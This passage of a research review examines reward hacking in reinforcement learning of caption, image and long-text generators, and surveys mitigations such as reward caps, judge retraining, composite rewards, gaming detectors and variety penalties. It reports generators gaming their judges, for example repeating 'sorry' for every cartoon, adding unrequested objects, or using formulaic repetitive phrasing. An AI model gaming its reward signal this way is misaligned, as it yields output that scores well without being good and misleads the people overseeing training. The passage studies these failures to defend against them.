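A cap stops rewarding an output once its score reaches a limit $c$, so the reward is $\min(r, c)$. Ba and colleagues apply a related idea to pictures. Different prompts have different highest attainable scores, and a generator that keeps pursuing a higher score on a prompt with a low ceiling can only do so by exploiting the judge. (They blame a constant target that earlier methods put in the loss. In the formula they give, however, the constant has no effect on the gradient, so the trouble is that the pursuit never ends.)

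One method generates many pictures per prompt and scores them with several judges. It keeps each picture that no other picture matches or beats on every judge. The scores of these pictures become the target for that prompt, and training moves the scores of weaker pictures towards it by the shortest route. GPT-4o checks for early signs of gaming. When it finds them, training goes back to an earlier checkpoint and continues without the judge responsible.

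After training, 48% of the pictures scored higher than the baseline's on two judges at once, and the method won nearly 80% of human comparisons. The human result is encouraging, but it does not show how much the limits contributed, because it covers the whole method, including a later stage that uses the more accurate judges to help raise the targets.

A cap would probably not have helped in Lange's fast humour-only run. The generator repeated one caption for every cartoon, and that caption scored no higher than a good baseline caption, so a cap at that level would not have reduced its reward. Caps remove the incentive to seek scores outside the normal range, but they don't lower the reward for bad captions that score within it.

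#### Ignoring small differences

Lange tested one change to the score on humour. His judge was much more accurate when two captions differed widely in quality, so he tried ignoring any caption within 0.5 or 1.0 standard deviations of its group's average by setting its advantage to zero. Neither version beat ordinary GRPO on the humour score.

This may be because he measured closeness relative to the spread of the group's scores, so a tiny lead can clear the threshold when the scores are almost the same. Among four jokes scoring 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last passes even the stricter filter. A threshold on the raw difference, such as 0.1 points, would have excluded the whole group. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Li and colleagues did, has a similar effect.

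### Repairing the judge

Sometimes the fix is to remove a faulty part of the reward, as OpenAI did with the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins, or to hide a cue from the judge, as Larson did with laughter. Lange's judge had never seen broken captions, so he added some to its training data, including empty strings, repeated words, stray punctuation and loops of text, and gave them all a humour score of zero.

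Before using the new judge, he required it to score real captions above broken ones in at least 80% of validation samples. He tried one version with one real caption per broken caption and another with two real captions per broken caption. Both failed this test, and "sorry" repeated 44 times still outscored natural captions, so he never trained a generator against either version.

During training, the judge learned to tell the synthetic captions from real ones with an accuracy of 0.999, but its accuracy on human captions fell from 0.814 to 0.624. According to Lange, the zeros stretched the scale and squeezed the best human captions into a narrow band, where the judge could no longer separate them. He doesn't explain why the starting accuracy of 0.814 is well above the 65% he reports for his judge elsewhere, so the size of the fall is more informative than the accuracy before or after it.

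He also doesn't explain how near-perfect accuracy in training fits with failing the 80% check. The judge may have memorised the patterns of the added strings. If the 44 repeats were one "sorry" for each of 44 cartoons, a simpler explanation is that a single "sorry" is an ordinary word and looks like none of the broken captions he added. It might even be a passable caption for one of the cartoons. The fault is then its use for all of them, which a judge that scores one caption at a time can't detect.

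Broken captions were so easy to recognise that a separate filter could reject them without changing the judge's ranking of real ones. The humour score therefore did not have to reflect whether a caption was broken. However, Larson's fluency filter also rejected some witty replies.

#### Fresh human labels

Lange wrote the broken captions himself, so they covered only failures he could anticipate. The alternative is to pause training periodically, show people pairs of captions from the current generator, and retrain the judge on their choices. If the generator has found a string that the judge overrates, it will appear in the pairs and people will reject it. The new labels also train the judge to compare competent captions by the same writer, which the filtered contest data hardly does.

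Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that each extra round of labelling will raise the final quality, but they did not test this prediction. Their judges needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, so a round of new labels might take about as much work as Lange's whole human study, with the labels spread over many more cartoons. Updating an existing judge could take less work.

Asking people only about captions on which several judges disagree may be no more efficient than choosing captions at random. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of reward models in which this kind of selection did no better than random choice. It would also miss captions that every judge overrates. None of the four humour experiments collected new human labels during training.

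Training a judge on more ordinary human votes helps, at least with images. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained image generators against versions of one judge that had learned from different numbers of votes. With about 10,000 votes, the trained generator beat the untrained one in 53.7% of comparisons, rising to 60.7% with 100,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with about 5.6 million. The votes came from more than 100 image generators over 14 months, so the experiment does not show what fresh labels on a single changing generator would add.

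### Composite rewards

Ban and colleagues found that even a judge trained on millions of human votes was not enough. Its score kept rising during training while picture quality levelled off and then fell. They therefore combined its score with three other signals, all from a language model that answers yes-or-no questions about the picture.

Each prompt has a checklist of questions about whether the picture contains what the user requested, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. A second checklist covers unwanted additions. It applies only to prompts that must be followed strictly, because an extra figure in an Impressionist picture of a country road may be welcome. The last signal checks for known ways of gaming the preference score, which the researchers found by reviewing 205 failures of an already trained generator. Some pictures contained garbled text that nobody had requested,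 and others looked like photographs when the user had requested a drawing.

They rescale each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before adding them, so that no reward dominates just because its scores vary more. This is the imbalance that probably turned Lange's mixed run on headlines into a run on surprise. The detector for gaming does not add anything to the total. If it finds a fault, it cancels a positive preference score $z$ and leaves a negative one alone:

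$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

where $v$ is 1 if the detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise.

The table gives the share of comparisons that each version won against the untrained FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator, on 1,000 prompts:

| Reward in training | Gemini-3.5-flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
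| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus detector for gaming | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Combining the preference and content rewards worked much better than using either alone under both outside judges. The gain from penalising unwanted additions is less certain because it was 5.3 points under Gemini but only 0.4 under GPT-5.4. The pattern reversed when PickScore supplied the preference reward, with a gain of 0.4 points under Gemini and 7.4 under GPT-5.4.

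With the gaming detector, clean text accounted for 9% of the generator's wins instead of 3%, but the overall win rate did not rise. Averaging the weights of the two generators combined some of their strengths and requires no extra computation when generating pictures.

Blind votes by people on the Arena website confirmed the overall improvement. The merged generator's rating was 69 points above the original's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The version without the detector gained 57 points, and the 12-point difference is within the margin of error. People did not rate the version with the detector on its own. Ban and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same Gemini judge to choose the best of five checkpoints and to produce the results, so the win rates in the table are probably a little too high.

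Such a reward requires a lot of computation and some human work. The checklists have about 18 questions on requested content per prompt, and each training step produced 1,152 pictures, so the language model might have to answer about 21,000 questions per step. Somebody also has to go through the failures to find out what the detector should detect.

#### Each term as another target

In the experiments, adding rewards gave the generator new things to game. Training on preference and requested content led it to insert extra objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. For example, one prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the picture also had a solid wooden horse on the table. Penalising unwanted additions on every prompt produced the opposite fault, a background reduced to a flat white field, and lowered the win rate under Gemini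 from 64.2% to 60.5%.

*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports similar problems in a model trained to write long texts, with rewards that included length and style. The model used formulaic openings such as "Early morning", chose sophisticated-sounding words, and repeated itself with slight changes in wording that made the repetition hard to detect.

Ban and colleagues use the one-sided rule for the detector to limit gaming. When they instead rewarded the generator for passing the detector's checks, its win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6%. With PickScore as the preference judge, it fell from 57.1% to 41.9%, which is worse than no training. Under that reward, a generator can earn a bonus for every picture without garbled text, even a dull one, whereas the one-sided rule gives no bonus for this.

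The rule leaves some incentive to game the detector. A picture keeps its full preference score if the detector misses its fault, so the generator still gains by finding subtler versions of the same fault. For example, if a humour detector rejected jokes with a second joke attached, the generator might learn to work the second joke into the first.

Cancelling a positive score may also be too mild a penalty for broken text, because it leaves the caption with an average preference score. In creative writing, *RLMR* (2025) gives a negative advantage to any response that breaks an explicit requirement, however well written it is, and reports that people preferred the results. Larson's session score is harsher still, since one format error sets it to zero. His generator made fewer format errors but hardly became funnier, so a composite reward still depends on its humour judge for any gain in humour.

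#### Rewarding attention to the drawing

Many of Lange's captions ignored the cartoon, which suggests adding a reward for using it. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, use one, although they train models to understand captions rather than write them. The model sees a New Yorker cartoon, reasons about it, and then picks the caption that belongs to it or the one people preferred. The reward is

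$$R = \lambda_a R_a + \lambda_f R_f + \mathbb{1}[R_a = 1]\,(\lambda_p R_p + \lambda_s R_s)$$

where $R_a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $R_f$ checks the format, $R_p$ rewards reasoning that refers to important details of the drawing, and $R_s$ rewards a style based on advice from caption writers. The $\lambda$ values are weights. A language model judges detail and style, using up to ten short descriptions of each cartoon.

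The indicator $\mathbb{1}[R_a = 1]$ limits the rewards for detail and style to correct answers, so a model can't earn them by listing objects and then choosing at random. With this safeguard in place, Vural and colleagues removed the KL penalty and found that the reasoning became more coherent. Their largest model chose the preferred caption 76.1% of the time, more often than non-experts did. That figure reflects two earlier training stages as well as the rewards.

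Caption writing has no correct answer to fill the role of $R_a$. A developer could reward attention to the drawing only when the humour score is above the baseline's average, but this protection would be only as good as the humour judge. Without that condition, a generator could earn the reward by describing the scene. Lange's image-based generator drifted towards description when its reward included a measure of how well the caption matched the picture. Using a model like Vural and colleagues' as the judge might be more promising, since Lange's judge often overlooked the drawing. However, Vural and colleagues did not test their model on captions by a generator in training.

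### Rewards for variety

Rewarding unusual words does not produce variety, and Lange's runs with the originality score collapsed even sooner than the humour-only run. Training has to compare outputs with one another to reward variety.

Li and colleagues reduce the reward for repeated responses within each GRPO group. A trained classifier decides whether two responses say essentially the same thing, and they multiply each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it. Suppose six of eight captions make the same joke and score 0.8, while the other two differ from all the others and score 0.6. Each of the six differs from only two of the other seven, so its reward falls to 0.23, while the two distinct captions keep their 0.6.

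In tests on chat and creative writing, models trained this way scored higher on both quality and novelty than models trained on quality alone. Automatic judges rated quality, and the tests did not measure whether people found the outputs funny.

In the example, a distinct caption scoring only 0.25 would still get a higher reward than any of the six that score 0.8, so a weak joke can win by being different. This advantage shrinks as the group becomes more varied. The multiplication also requires positive scores, but Lange's judge gives many captions negative ones. Multiplying −0.8 by a larger share would lower a caption's reward for being distinct. Converting the scores to probabilities first would avoid this.

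Comparing captions only within a group also misses repetition across cartoons. A generator could learn eight stock captions and use all eight for every cartoon, and each group would still look varied. Comparing each caption with some written for other cartoons would expose this, and would also have caught a generator that gives every drawing the caption "sorry".
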